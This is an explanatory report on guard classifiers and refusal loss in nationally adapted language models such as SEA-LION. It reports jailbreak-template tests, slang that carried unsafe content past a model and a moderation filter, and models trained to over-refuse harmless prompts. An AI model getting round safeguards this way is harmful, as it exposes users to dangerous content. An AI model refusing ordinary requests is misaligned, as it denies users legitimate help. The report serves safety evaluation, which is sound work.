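# Local-language guard classifiers for adapted national language models

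## Guard classifiers and adapted national models

A guard classifier, or guard, is a model that labels text as safe or harmful, often with a harm category such as hate speech or self-harm. It works alongside a chatbot and checks users' messages, the chatbot's answers or both. An adapted national model is one that a government, university or company makes by further training someone else's open-weight model on the languages of its own country or region. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's trained parameters. The further training can weaken the original model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which leaves more for a guard to catch. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) note in *SEA-Guard* that most guards are designed mainly for English.

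### How developers adapt a model

SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network, is a family of models from AI Singapore, a programme funded by Singapore's National Research Foundation. Two Singapore newspapers use it to translate their articles into Chinese, The Straits Times reported in *SPH Media launches multilingual editions of key news titles* (2026). Leslie Teo, who heads the team, told 何 in *AI連何時會吃榴槤都懂！新加坡讓巨頭繞不過它* that the team trained its first model from scratch but now mostly adapts existing ones.

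Developers first choose an open-weight base model to adapt. In *SEA-LION*, Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) chose two for version 3, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Google's Gemma 2 9B. The next step is continued pre-training, in which the model is still trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in running text, but the text is now largely local. Ng and colleagues tried several mixtures in runs of 10 billion tokens each, then settled on 55% Southeast Asian languages, 25% English and 20% code for a full run of 200 billion tokens. They credit the English share with limiting catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities as a network learns new material.

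Continued pre-training still wore down the models' ability to follow instructions, and instruction tuning, which trains a model on pairs of a request and a good answer, had to restore it. Ng and colleagues used about 9.5 million pairs, mostly English and heavy on mathematics and code, and then another 7.3 million, of which larger Gemma and Qwen models had generated 5 million in Southeast Asian languages. On IFEval, an English test of whether a model obeys explicit instructions, the original Llama model scored 77.03. The adapted one scored 62.89 after the first round of tuning and 78.78 after the second. Ng and colleagues then applied preference tuning, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. At several points they also merged the parameters of different models, including the original Llama, into one model, partly to recover abilities lost in training. Developers usually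 instil refusal in these same late stages, so adaptation puts it at risk.

AI Singapore trained later versions in different ways. According to *OpenSeal* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026), continued pre-training for version 4 used about 500 billion tokens for the model based on Gemma 3 and about 100 billion for the one based on Alibaba's Qwen 3. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* collection also includes a model based on Apertus, an open model from Switzerland. According to AI Singapore's model card *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, the team built this version 4.5 model from Qwen3.6-27B without continued pre-training, using only merging and distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a larger one.

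The newest SEA-LION release is built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. AI Singapore's technical report, *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), reports that the larger of the two models scores 63.44 on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own test suite for the region's languages, compared with 49.30 for its base model. The gains are uneven, partly because the team kept Nemotron's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. It produces roughly five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as the previous SEA-LION tokeniser, so the same number of training tokens covers less text in those languages.

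### Safety inside the model and around it

Model-level safety is safe behaviour trained into the model itself, mainly refusal of harmful requests. Because this behaviour is stored in the parameters, anyone who downloads the model gets it too, and anyone who trains the model further may change it, intentionally or not. System-level filtering is screening by components outside the model, such as guards. Further training of the model does not change the guard, and an operator can replace the guard without changing the model. But a filter protects only the systems it is installed in. An adapted model run on a laptop without a guard has only the refusals that remain in its parameters.

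Google DeepMind's account of how the Gemma-based version 4 came about, *AI Singapore*, describes post-training (all the tuning that follows pre-training) as the stage where a model learns, among other things, to respond safely. On the card for the version 4.5 model, AI Singapore warns that it "has not been aligned for safety" and tells developers to do their own safety tuning and take security measures. This is a disclaimer, not a test result, and the model may retain some or all of whatever refusal training Alibaba gave Qwen3.6-27B. The evaluations on the card cover language ability, conversation and instruction following. AI Singapore did not test the model against adversarial prompts, which people write to get round safeguards.

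A leaderboard's "safety" score may not show whether a model refuses harmful requests either. SEA-HELM now has such a score, but it comes from a task in which the model acts as a guard, identifying culturally inappropriate prompts and responses. On a scale normalised against random guessing, the larger version 4.8 model scored 65.55 in Tamil, where its base had scored 0, and 49.32 in Indonesian, where its base had scored 55.19. Neither change shows how often the model would refuse a harmful request in those languages, because a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still comply.

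### Two prompts on their way through

A guard can work as an input filter, which checks the user's prompt before it reaches the model, or as an output filter, which checks the model's response before it reaches the user. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built a guard for Singapore's mixture of languages, and *LIONGUARD 2* shows it filtering both the input and output of one chatbot.

Tasawong and colleagues give the example of a harmful prompt asking how to steal patients' electronic health records from a hospital database. If a user writes this request in slangy Malay and the input filter flags it, the exchange ends there. If the filter misses it, the prompt reaches the model, which declines if its refusals are intact. Otherwise the model writes the instructions, and only the output filter can stop them from reaching the user.

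So harm gets through only if all three fail. Unfortunately they can fail together, because slang that defeats the input filter may defeat the other two as well. Tan and colleagues give an example in which Singaporean acronyms and slang drew unsafe content out of a chatbot. The content got past both the model's own safety training and OpenAI's moderation classifier, though LionGuard 2 flagged it. (The guard's own developers chose the example, so it shows that such failures happen, not how often.)

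A harmless prompt can also go unanswered. On the version 4.5 card, AI Singapore gives a sample request in Malay for a four-room flat near Tampines under $500,000 and an estimate of the monthly loan payments. An input filter with poor Malay might flag the request, or the model might refuse it for no good reason. The output filter might flag the answer, for instance if its harm taxonomy (the list of harm categories, with definitions, that a guard is trained or told to detect) counts financial advice as a harm. Flagging harmless text as harmful is called over-blocking, and a mistake at any one of these three points is enough to deny the user an answer. Each added filter is therefore another opportunity to over-block as well as to catch harmful text.

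Some prompts look harmless only to people unfamiliar with the culture. Tasawong and colleagues describe one that assumes everyone in Indonesia is Muslim. ShieldGemma, Google's guard classifier, let it through, and the chatbot's answer repeated the assumption. Catching such a prompt requires knowledge of Indonesian society more than of the language. They also found that ShieldGemma performed much worse on responses than on prompts in their Southeast Asian cultural tests, so a guard that filters prompts well may still filter responses poorly.

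Developers build guards in three main ways:

- A small classifier reads an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text; LionGuard 2 works like this, with a classifier of only 0.85 million parameters on top of an OpenAI embedding model.
- A fine-tuned language model reads the text itself and emits a verdict, as SEA-Guard does in sizes from 4 to 12 billion parameters.
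- A general-purpose model receives a written policy and judges each text against it, with no special training.

The last option is flexible but can be slow. To label SEA-Guard's training data, Tasawong and colleagues had general models reason about each text ten times. They report that this method is more than a hundred times slower than an ordinary guard that reasons once, which is acceptable for preparing a dataset but too slow for live chat.

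### How to measure a guard

Most guards give a text a score, say between 0 and 1, and the operator sets a threshold above which the text counts as harmful. For example, on a test with 100 harmful and 100 safe prompts, a hypothetical guard with a threshold of 0.5 might catch 80 of the harmful prompts and wrongly flag 20 of the safe ones.

Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard catches, here 80 of 100. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: the guard flagged 100 prompts in all and was right about 80. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that it flags, 20 of 100, and so measures over-blocking directly. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low if either of the two is low. That recall, precision and F1 all come to 80% at this threshold is an accident of the round numbers.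 Move the threshold and they part:

| Threshold for guard A | Harmful caught (of 100) | Safe flagged (of 100) | Recall | Precision | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95 | 50 | 95% | 66% | 78% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 60 | 5 | 60% | 92% | 73% | 5% |

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every possible threshold. It is 1 for a guard that scores every harmful item above every safe one. A guard that scores at random gets about the share of harmful items in the test, which is 0.5 here.

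F1 at a fixed threshold and AUPRC can rank two guards in opposite orders, because AUPRC depends only on the order in which a guard ranks the prompts, while F1 also depends on where its scores fall relative to the threshold. Suppose guard B scores every safe prompt below 0.2 and every harmful prompt between 0.2 and 0.6, with 40 of the 100 harmful prompts above 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, its precision is 100% but its recall is only 40%, so its F1 is 57%, far below A's. Its AUPRC is still 1, because a threshold of 0.2 would separate the harmful prompts from the safe ones without error, which no threshold does for A.

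The ranking that matters depends on the operator. An operator who leaves the threshold at 0.5 will get B's 57%, but one with a few hundred labelled local examples can find the better threshold and should prefer B. Tan and colleagues report F1 at a threshold of 0.5, while Tasawong and colleagues use AUPRC as their main measure, so a score of 75 in one paper is not comparable to a 75 in the other.

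The mix of safe and unsafe prompts in a test set also affects F1. Two of the English test sets that Tan and colleagues used contain only unsafe prompts, so false alarms are impossible and F1 depends only on recall. A guard that flagged every prompt would score 100 on them. In ordinary use, harmful prompts are likely to be rare, which lowers precision.

### Two questions and the evidence on them

An operator first needs to know whether a guard works in the local language and detects harms particular to the place. Developers' reports describe how they built a guard and how it scored on tests they chose. Category documents list what it is supposed to catch. Tests translated from English prompts can show whether a guard handles the language, but they cover the harms that English-speaking authors had in mind. Checking for local harms requires native tests, which speakers of the language write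 from scratch about local matters.

The other question is whether filtering replaces the refusals that a model has lost. Even an accurate guard might not, because it classifies text without changing what the model tends to write. Training experiments measure refusals before and after adaptation, which shows how many filtering would need to replace. Whole-system experiments run the guard and the model together and count the harmful responses that reach the user. Government deployments show which guards public agencies install and where they place them, though a deployed guard may still miss a lot of harmful text.

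## What language adaptation does to a model's refusals

By 2023 Meta was releasing Llama models that anyone could fine-tune (train further on their own data), and OpenAI offered fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo as a service. Qi and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that even widely used datasets with nothing harmful in them could weaken a model's safety training, though to a lesser extent than malicious fine-tuning, so a developer could weaken a model's refusals without meaning to.

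Further training can greatly reduce a model's refusals even when the data contains no harmful requests and no new language. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), researchers gave Llama 3 8B two kinds of refusal training, then trained each version on 7,473 school maths problems. On 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard English test, refusals fell from 60.6% to 16.2% in the version that had learned a fixed refusal, and from 67.7% to 34.2% in the version trained with a method meant to make refusals last.

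According to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), Upadhayay and Behzadan showed in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on harmless data in new or even artificial languages degrades its safety.

The size of the effect varies a lot, however. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of small Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models on harmless data that meant much the same in each of nine languages, then tested them in those languages. A model's safety afterwards depended on both the fine-tuning language and the test language. When asked for the most covert place in London to commit a murder, Llama 3.2 1B gave no harmful answer in any of three training runs if it was fine-tuned and tested in English, but with another combination of languages it gave one in all three. Changes in safety were also largely unrelated to changes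 in general ability, so a developer can't conclude from good results on ability tests that an adapted model's refusals survived.

### Base models and their adapted versions

A few thousand training examples is far less data than the billions of tokens used in continued pre-training for many national models. Comparing how a base model and a national model made from it respond to the same harmful prompts gives more direct evidence.

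Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, compared Meta's Llama 3 8B with two of its descendants, Typhoon from the Thai company SCBX and a Nordic model from the research centre AI Sweden. They wrote ten harmful requests, two each on crime, exploitation or abuse, hate speech, self-harm and sensitive history. They put each request into 75 jailbreak templates, which are ready-made framings meant to get round a model's refusals. Llama 3 8B complied with 15.6% of the resulting 750 prompts. Typhoon and the Nordic model complied about two to three times as often.

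Both models did poorly, but the result doesn't isolate adaptation as the cause. Ten requests are a small sample, even with many templates, and all the templates came from one attack tool. The interpretation also depends on which version of Llama 3 each developer started from, because Meta publishes a pre-trained version as well as a chat version with refusal training. A model built on the pre-trained version never had Meta's refusals to lose, so the gap would measure how much safety training its own developer added. Chae and colleagues note that neither developer had documented any safety measures. The Nordic model was also weak in Norwegian, where native speakers rated the fluency of its answers at 1.3 out of 5, against 2.6 for Llama 3 8B.

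In a Singapore test the drop in refusals was smaller, and most of the problem was already present in the base model. *Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B and SEA-LION v2.1, an older SEA-LION model built from it, on 12,500 unsafe Singlish prompts based on local forum posts. Llama refused 15.6% of the prompts and SEA-LION 9.3%. LionGuard, a Singlish guard made by GovTech, the government technology agency where most of the researchers work, classified 47.0% of Llama's responses and 50.5% of SEA-LION's as toxic.

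Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues (2026), in *ThaiSafetyBench*, compared more pairs and found that the adapted models were neither reliably safer nor reliably less safe than their bases. They put 1,954 harmful Thai prompts to 24 models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and Thai or Southeast Asian versions of them, and had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the answers. They suspect that the effect on safety depends on the quality of the adaptation data, for instance whether it includes safety examples, but they did not test this. About a fifth of the benchmark comes from an existing Thai safety dataset, and they say they took prompts from the data behind Typhoon 2's safety training. Several Typhoon 2 models were among the 24 and may have been trained on some of the prompts, which makes the comparison less reliable.

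The only figures for Indonesia don't compare adapted models with their base models, so they can't be used to measure the effect of adaptation. *IndoSafety* (2025) reports unsafe response rates on one of its test sets of 32% to 40% for the regional model Sailor2 and 25% to 45% for the Indonesian model SahabatAI. The general multilingual models had lower rates, at 19% to 24% for Llama 3.1 and 11% to 13% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen. These differences still matter to an Indonesian agency choosing between the models.

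A high refusal rate can also mislead if the model barely knows the language. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), an untuned model refused all 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a major West African language. But it was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts, and it often failed to engage with the Hausa text. If a developer taught such a model fluent Hausa, its refusal rate might fall because it could now answer. Users would then get more harmful text even though the model had lost no safety training.

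### Why refusals weaken

Researchers have proposed three main explanations, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Refusal training happens mostly in English. Lim and colleagues note that other languages make up only 3% of Llama 3's instruction data. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of safety training, cut harmful output by about 45% in languages with plenty of training data but by only 20% in languages with little.

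*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) examines where refusals fail inside three chat models. Across 23 languages, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. In the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it reads a text, Aziz and colleagues found a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts. They derived it from high-resource languages, and it still separated the prompts in low-resource ones. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower along this direction, so fewer reached the range where the models refuse. A small classifier on the activations, with its threshold reset for the new language, improved refusals in low-resource languages without any retraining. This supports the English explanation for general multilingual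 models and suggests that some missing refusals need only recalibration. It leaves open whether the same holds after billions of tokens of continued pre-training.

Continued pre-training may also overwrite refusals, through the same catastrophic forgetting that wore down SEA-LION's ability to follow instructions. The most relevant ablation (an experiment that removes or varies one ingredient) comes from a repair technique. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, subtracted the parameters of the pre-trained Llama 2 from those of its chat version. The difference, which they called the chat vector, contains everything that Meta's chat training had changed. They then added it to a Llama 2 that had gone through continued pre-training in Chinese:

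adapted chat model = adapted pre-trained model + (original chat model − original pre-trained model)

With the full chat vector, 2.5% of the 13-billion-parameter model's responses to prompts about insults were unsafe, compared with 47.5% with half the vector. Much of the safe behaviour therefore came from Meta's chat training, and a developer could transfer it to a model adapted to Chinese. Instruction tuning in Chinese also helped. Without any chat vector, 5.0% of the tuned model's responses were unsafe, and adding the full vector reduced this to 2.0%. The experiment compares ways of restoring safe behaviour, but does not measure how fast refusals fade during continued pre-training.

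Developers still use this technique. For *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), they added chat vectors to two Qwen3 models trained further on Cantonese, and average ability scores rose by 3.18% for the smaller model and fell by 2.55% for the larger. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, 2024) instead trains the chat model itself on the new language, then restores information from the original chat model. It reports more robust and competitive safety than with the chat vector. *BYOL* (2026) reports that merging helped preserve the English models' behaviour on bias and toxicity, but cautions that merging alone is unlikely to guarantee safety in other languages.

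The remaining explanation is that the instruction data contain no refusals. A developer who trains a model to answer millions of requests, none of which it should decline, is in effect training it to comply. The fall in refusals after the maths training fits this explanation, as do the weak results for Typhoon and the Nordic model, whose developers had documented no safety measures. But forgetting would produce the same results. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to adapt two copies of the same model with the same data, except that one copy's instruction data would also include refusals. Neither Chae and colleagues nor Ukarapol and colleagues did this, since they tested finished models whose training data they did not control.

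### Models that are less safe in English

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found that models often don't follow the pattern of being safest in English and less safe in rarer languages. They sent 315 harmful requests in each of 10 languages, ten times each, to 61 configurations of closed models and collected about 1.9 million responses. Each configuration is a model at one setting of its sampling randomness, and the 61 configurations cover 16 models. GPT-5.2 judged the responses and agreed with human annotators on more than 93% of a sample.

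Of the 61 configurations, 22 produced harmful responses most often in English: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Anthropic's Claude. Grok's rate of harmful responses was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, so the differences between languages were small. GPT models mostly behaved as expected and often had their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese.

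Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok looked safer in Bengali only because it failed to understand the question, like the Hausa model. They found incomprehension in 2.2% of cases, too few to change the result. When they repeated the study with another set of prompts, 22 of the 53 configurations were again worst in English, but eight Grok configurations had dropped out of that group and eight GPT ones had joined it, so the pattern depends partly on the prompts.

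To separate the possible causes, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It treats each model as a test-taker and each prompt as a question:

P(safe response) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ converts any number into a probability. A model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The difficulty of the prompt in English is β, the extra difficulty of the language as a whole is γ, and τ is any further difficulty specific to this prompt in this language. α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. Grok without step-by-step reasoning had low general safety, with θ averaging −0.36 compared with 0.92 across all configurations. Its δ was mostly positive outside English, which raised its safety a little in those languages. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in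 τ.

None of these models had gone through national adaptation, so the study doesn't show whether adaptation weakens refusals. It does cast doubt on using a base model's English refusal rate to estimate its refusal rate in Thai or Javanese. Developers need to measure the base model in the local language first, or they may attribute to adaptation a difference that was already there.

The findings may not carry over to open models. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, a test of national-security prompts, switching from English to Korean reduced harmful responses. When the requests were made directly, without the jailbreak wording, the switch still reduced harmful responses slightly in closed models but increased them in open ones.

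### Training refusals back in

Lim and colleagues then trained SEA-LION v2.1 to refuse unsafe prompts. They made the prompts by placing forum posts in conversational templates. For unsafe prompts, they used refusals written by GPT-4o as the good answers and SEA-LION's own answers as the bad ones. For safe prompts, they kept SEA-LION's original answers as good ones. They compared instruction tuning with two kinds of preference tuning, using 25,000 examples for each. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only single answers labelled good or bad, so it can also learn from safe prompts that have just one answer.

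| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts with a toxic response | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v2.1 | 9.3% | 50.5% | 0.2% |
| With instruction tuning | 98.5% | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| With DPO | 92.7% | 7.4% | 69.4% |
| With instruction tuning, then KTO | 99.6% | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| The same, without safe prompts in KTO | 99.3% | 8.4% | 30.6% |

DPO alone produced a model that refused more than two-thirds of harmless prompts (last column), and removing the safe prompts from KTO training raised that refusal rate from 1.0% to 30.6%. A model trained only on prompts it should refuse learns to refuse many harmless ones too, so developers need examples of harmless local speech as much as harmful ones.

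Lim and colleagues claim a 99% reduction in toxicity in their abstract, but their results show a reduction of about 83%, from 50.5% of responses to 8.7%. Even 8.7% is odd for a model that refuses 99.6% of the prompts. At least 8% of its responses must have counted as both refusals and toxic, perhaps because the refusals repeated offensive words. Scores on a set of general benchmarks fell modestly, by an average of 2.89%. But the toxicity test used prompts from the same dataset as the training prompts, and GovTech's own guard judged the responses. On ToxiGen, a separate test about minority groups, toxic responses fell from 19.5% to 5.9%. Both tests concern offensive text, so they provide little evidence about how the model handles requests for, say, bomb-making instructions.

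Refusal training can spread to related languages. *IndoSafety* reports that tuning Sailor2 on safety data in formal Indonesian alone also made it safer in Javanese and Sundanese, with only a marginal loss of ability. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) used templates to generate safety training data in many languages, and safety improved nearly as much in languages missing from the data as in those included. However, the models often refused more harmless prompts that closely resembled harmful ones. The increase was slight for the Swiss model Apertus and substantial for Olmo, another open model. A round of DPO on the models' own answers then reduced these refusals, and most attacks still failed.

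Jung and Kim (2026), in *Korean Culture into LLM Alignment*, wanted refusals to also be useful to Korean users. For example, a model that declines to forge a resident registration number should name the Resident Registration Act and point to lawful ways of proving one's identity. They had one model rephrase harmful Korean requests until a Korean target model, A.X 3.1, gave a harmful answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 then each wrote a safe answer to the same request, following a written policy based on Korean law and norms, and a judge model picked the best. In one case, a user wants to turn parents on a local online forum against progressive teachers. The harmful answer supplies tactics, while the preferred answer declines and explains how to raise a concern about political bias through the school.

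Jung and Kim used 10,000 such pairs for DPO on six open-weight models, three of them Korean. They measured the share of safe responses on KorSET, a Korean test from *CAGE* (Kim and colleagues, 2026). *CAGE* found that prompts grounded in Korean culture expose more failures than direct translations do.

| Model | Safe responses before | Safe responses after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.X 4.0 Light | 78.94% | 88.97% | +10.03 |
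| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 80.38% | 81.81% | +1.43 |
| Kanana 1.5 8B | 79.85% | 86.26% | +6.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84.43% | 88.84% | +4.41 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.84% | 77.50% | +0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.81% | 69.39% | +16.58 |

Every model improved, by an average of 6.59 points, though Gemma improved very little. Llama gained the most but still finished below every other model's starting score. Ability in Korean hardly changed, and the largest drop on any general benchmark was 1.22 points, on a coding test. The gains may be specific to tests like KorSET, because the training data follow the harm taxonomy of CAGE, which also produced KorSET, according to the conference abstract of *Korean Culture into LLM Alignment*. Jung and Kim aimed to avoid needless refusals, but none of their six benchmarks measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

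Safety tuning can also have side effects that a safety test would miss. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), researchers tuned a Korean model based on Qwen3.8-27B with 2,757 preference pairs about social bias. Stray text in other languages appeared in 9.11% of the base model's responses, 4.87% after an earlier round of style tuning, and 20.72% after the safety tuning.

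### From tested models to deployed ones

Most of these models are older or smaller than what a national programme now offers. Since SEA-LION v2.1, AI Singapore has changed its training methods and moved to other base models, whose refusal behaviour differs before any adaptation. The older model's six-point drop on Singlish prompts is therefore little guide to the newest one. Measuring the change would require running the same prompts through each release and its base model.

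How a model is deployed may also affect its refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), an English-only study of fairly small models, lists several influences that its experiments left out, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), sampling randomness, and quantisation, which stores parameters at lower precision so that a model can run on cheaper hardware. An agency that deploys an adapted model sets all of these, and may add its own safety tuning that outsiders never see.

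The experiments also do not reflect how people use a chatbot. Chae and colleagues did not test attacks over several turns or models that can use tools, and Ukarapol and colleagues used only simple prompts. The test sets consist largely or entirely of harmful requests, whereas a public service might receive very few. The harm from an extra 10% of missed refusals would depend on how often the service's users make such requests and in which languages, which the operator could learn only from its own logs.

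## General multilingual guards and translated tests

A developer with no guard for the local language can download a general one. Meta built Llama Guard and Google built ShieldGemma by fine-tuning their own language models. PolyGuard, from a largely academic team, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, both from 2025, are meant to cover more languages. Their developers report good scores in many languages, but many of those scores come from tests translated from English.

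### How Llama Guard reaches a verdict

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built the first version of Meta's Llama Guard from the smallest Llama 2 model. Its input has four parts: an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's, a numbered list of harm categories with what each one allows and forbids, the conversation, and the required output format. The guard writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed on the next line by the numbers of the violated categories. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe under the criminal planning category.

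The verdict is a single token, so an operator can also get a score from it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the score is the probability that the first token is "unsafe". If that probability is 0.3, the guard will normally write "safe", but an operator with a threshold of 0.25 will still flag the text. Llama Guard 3 works the same way, according to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* model card.

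Operators can also edit the category list, since it is part of the input. Inan and colleagues trained the guard to follow such edits. In some training examples they removed categories that the text did not violate, and in others they removed the violated categories and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also had some success with new categories that appeared only in the input, with or without two to four examples of each.

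The Singaporean request for a flat and a loan estimate could fall under Llama Guard 3 and 4's category for specialised financial, medical or legal advice. A housing agency could delete that category, provided that these later versions still follow edits to their category list. It could also add a category for a local harm, but the guard would still need to understand the local text well enough to apply it.

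### How ShieldGemma differs

ShieldGemma judges one policy at a time. In *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's team describes an input that contains the user's message, one rule, such as a ban on hate speech, and a question about whether the message breaks that rule. The answer must start with "Yes" or "No". For a chatbot's response the question is similar, and the user's message serves as context. The score compares the probabilities of the two answers:

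score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a token, and T and α are settings that make scores more or less extreme. With T = 1 and α = 0, the formula reduces to P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), so the score is 0.33 if P(Yes) is 0.3 and P(No) is 0.6. A larger α pulls every score towards 0.5.

Google trained ShieldGemma on six harms: sexually explicit content, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence, and obscenity or profanity. To check a text for all six, an operator asks the model about each harm separately and takes the highest score. This needs more computation than one pass of Llama Guard, but the operator gets a separate score for each harm and can, for example, be stricter about hate speech than about swearing. Llama Guard can do this too if the operator lists only one category at a time.

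### Languages claimed and languages measured

A guard can often process languages in which nobody has measured its accuracy, because its underlying model was pre-trained on many languages. Some of what the guard learned about harm in English may also carry over to those languages. A developer's list of supported languages is therefore a poor guide to which languages the guard can handle or which it has been tested in.

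| Guard | Languages the developer covers | Non-English training data | Accuracy the developer published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai | Human-written and synthetic | English, and each of the other seven |
| Llama Guard 4 | The same eight | The same, plus expert-written and translated text | English, and an average for the other seven |
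| ShieldGemma | English | None in the synthetic data | English |
| PolyGuard | 17 languages | Machine translations and real conversations | Averages over languages |
| Qwen3Guard | 119 languages and dialects | Machine translations into 15 languages | 40 languages for prompts, 17 for responses |

The model card for Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* lists only two Asian languages, Thai and Hindi, so a developer in Indonesia, Korea or Japan would be using the guard outside its official coverage.

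The list has not grown since. Meta's 2025 *Llama Guard 4 12B* card reports an in-house test of responses. The guard caught 69% of harmful responses in English but only 43% on average in the other seven languages. It also flagged fewer safe responses in those languages, 3% compared with 11% in English. Both rates may be lower because the guard gives lower scores to text in other languages, in which case a lower threshold might catch some of the harmful responses it missed. Aziz and colleagues found a similar shift inside chat models. The card doesn't include AUPRC, which would help to check this. Meta published F1 and a false positive rate for each of the seven languages for Llama Guard 3 but only the average for Llama Guard 4, so a Thai agency can't tell whether recall in Thai is above or below 43%. Compared with Llama Guard 3, F1 rose by 8 points in English and did not change in the other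 languages.

Google's team generated ShieldGemma's synthetic training data only in English and notes as a limitation that language models may struggle with implicit harm in cultural contexts. ShieldGemma still did better on prompts than the other existing guards in Tasawong and colleagues' Southeast Asian cultural tests, so English-only training data is not enough reason to rule out a guard.

*ShieldGemma 2* (2025) moderates images, so it does not replace the text guard. Other developers have continued to release guards in 2026. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a compact guard against jailbreaks and disguised attacks. It cites YuFeng-XGuard, which emphasises reasoning, and SingGuard, which adapts to an operator's policy and handles more than text. NVIDIA also has a multilingual guard, trained on data in nine languages.

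### How PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard got their languages

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built a guard for 17 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish, Swedish and Thai. They trained it on 1.91 million examples. About 1.47 million came from machine-translating WildGuardMix, an English collection of prompts and responses with safety labels. The other 0.43 million came from real conversations between people and chatbots.

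Two open models translated the English texts: TowerInstruct for the nine languages it supports, and NLLB for the rest, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Thai. Each text was split into chunks, which were translated separately and rejoined. Each translation kept the label of its English original.

To compare the translation models, Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate their translations of 1,725 English test items. It rated 87% of TowerInstruct's French translations of prompts as entirely correct, but only 28% of its translations of responses. Most of the other response translations had a few errors, and about 5% were bad. Poor translations in the training data did little harm. Removing them mostly raised scores for the version of PolyGuard based on Mistral's Ministral and mostly lowered scores for the one based on Qwen2.5. Kumar and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, that noisy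 training text may resemble the noisy text in the tests.

Alibaba's Qwen team claims in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) that its guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but the 1.19 million training examples are concentrated in a few of them. Chinese makes up 27% and English 22%, followed by Korean at 10% and Indonesian at 5%. Thai has 2.5%, and all languages outside the top 13 share 5.6%. The team translated the original data into 15 more languages with its own translation model, Qwen-MT, and checked the results with automatic tests and a manual review of random samples. It describes no translation for about a hundred of the 119 languages, so in those the guard depends mainly on what the underlying Qwen3 model had already learned.

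Qwen3Guard has three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. Operators can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The Qwen team intends the controversial label for text on which reasonable policies differ. To assign it, the team trained models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples and found the texts that the models classified differently. The label therefore marks text whose classification depends on the mix of training data, and this may have little to do with differences between, say, Thai and American norms.

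### Scores by language

The Qwen team also published the most detailed comparison by language. It ran several guards on RTP-LX, a test of toxic prompts, and reported F1 for ten languages and an average for 30 others. These are some of the results:

| Guard | English | Chinese | Indonesian | Korean | Arabic | 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 47.4 | 50.7 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
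| Llama Guard 4 12B | 37.6 | 35.1 | 40.7 | 42.1 | 44.4 | 42.7 |
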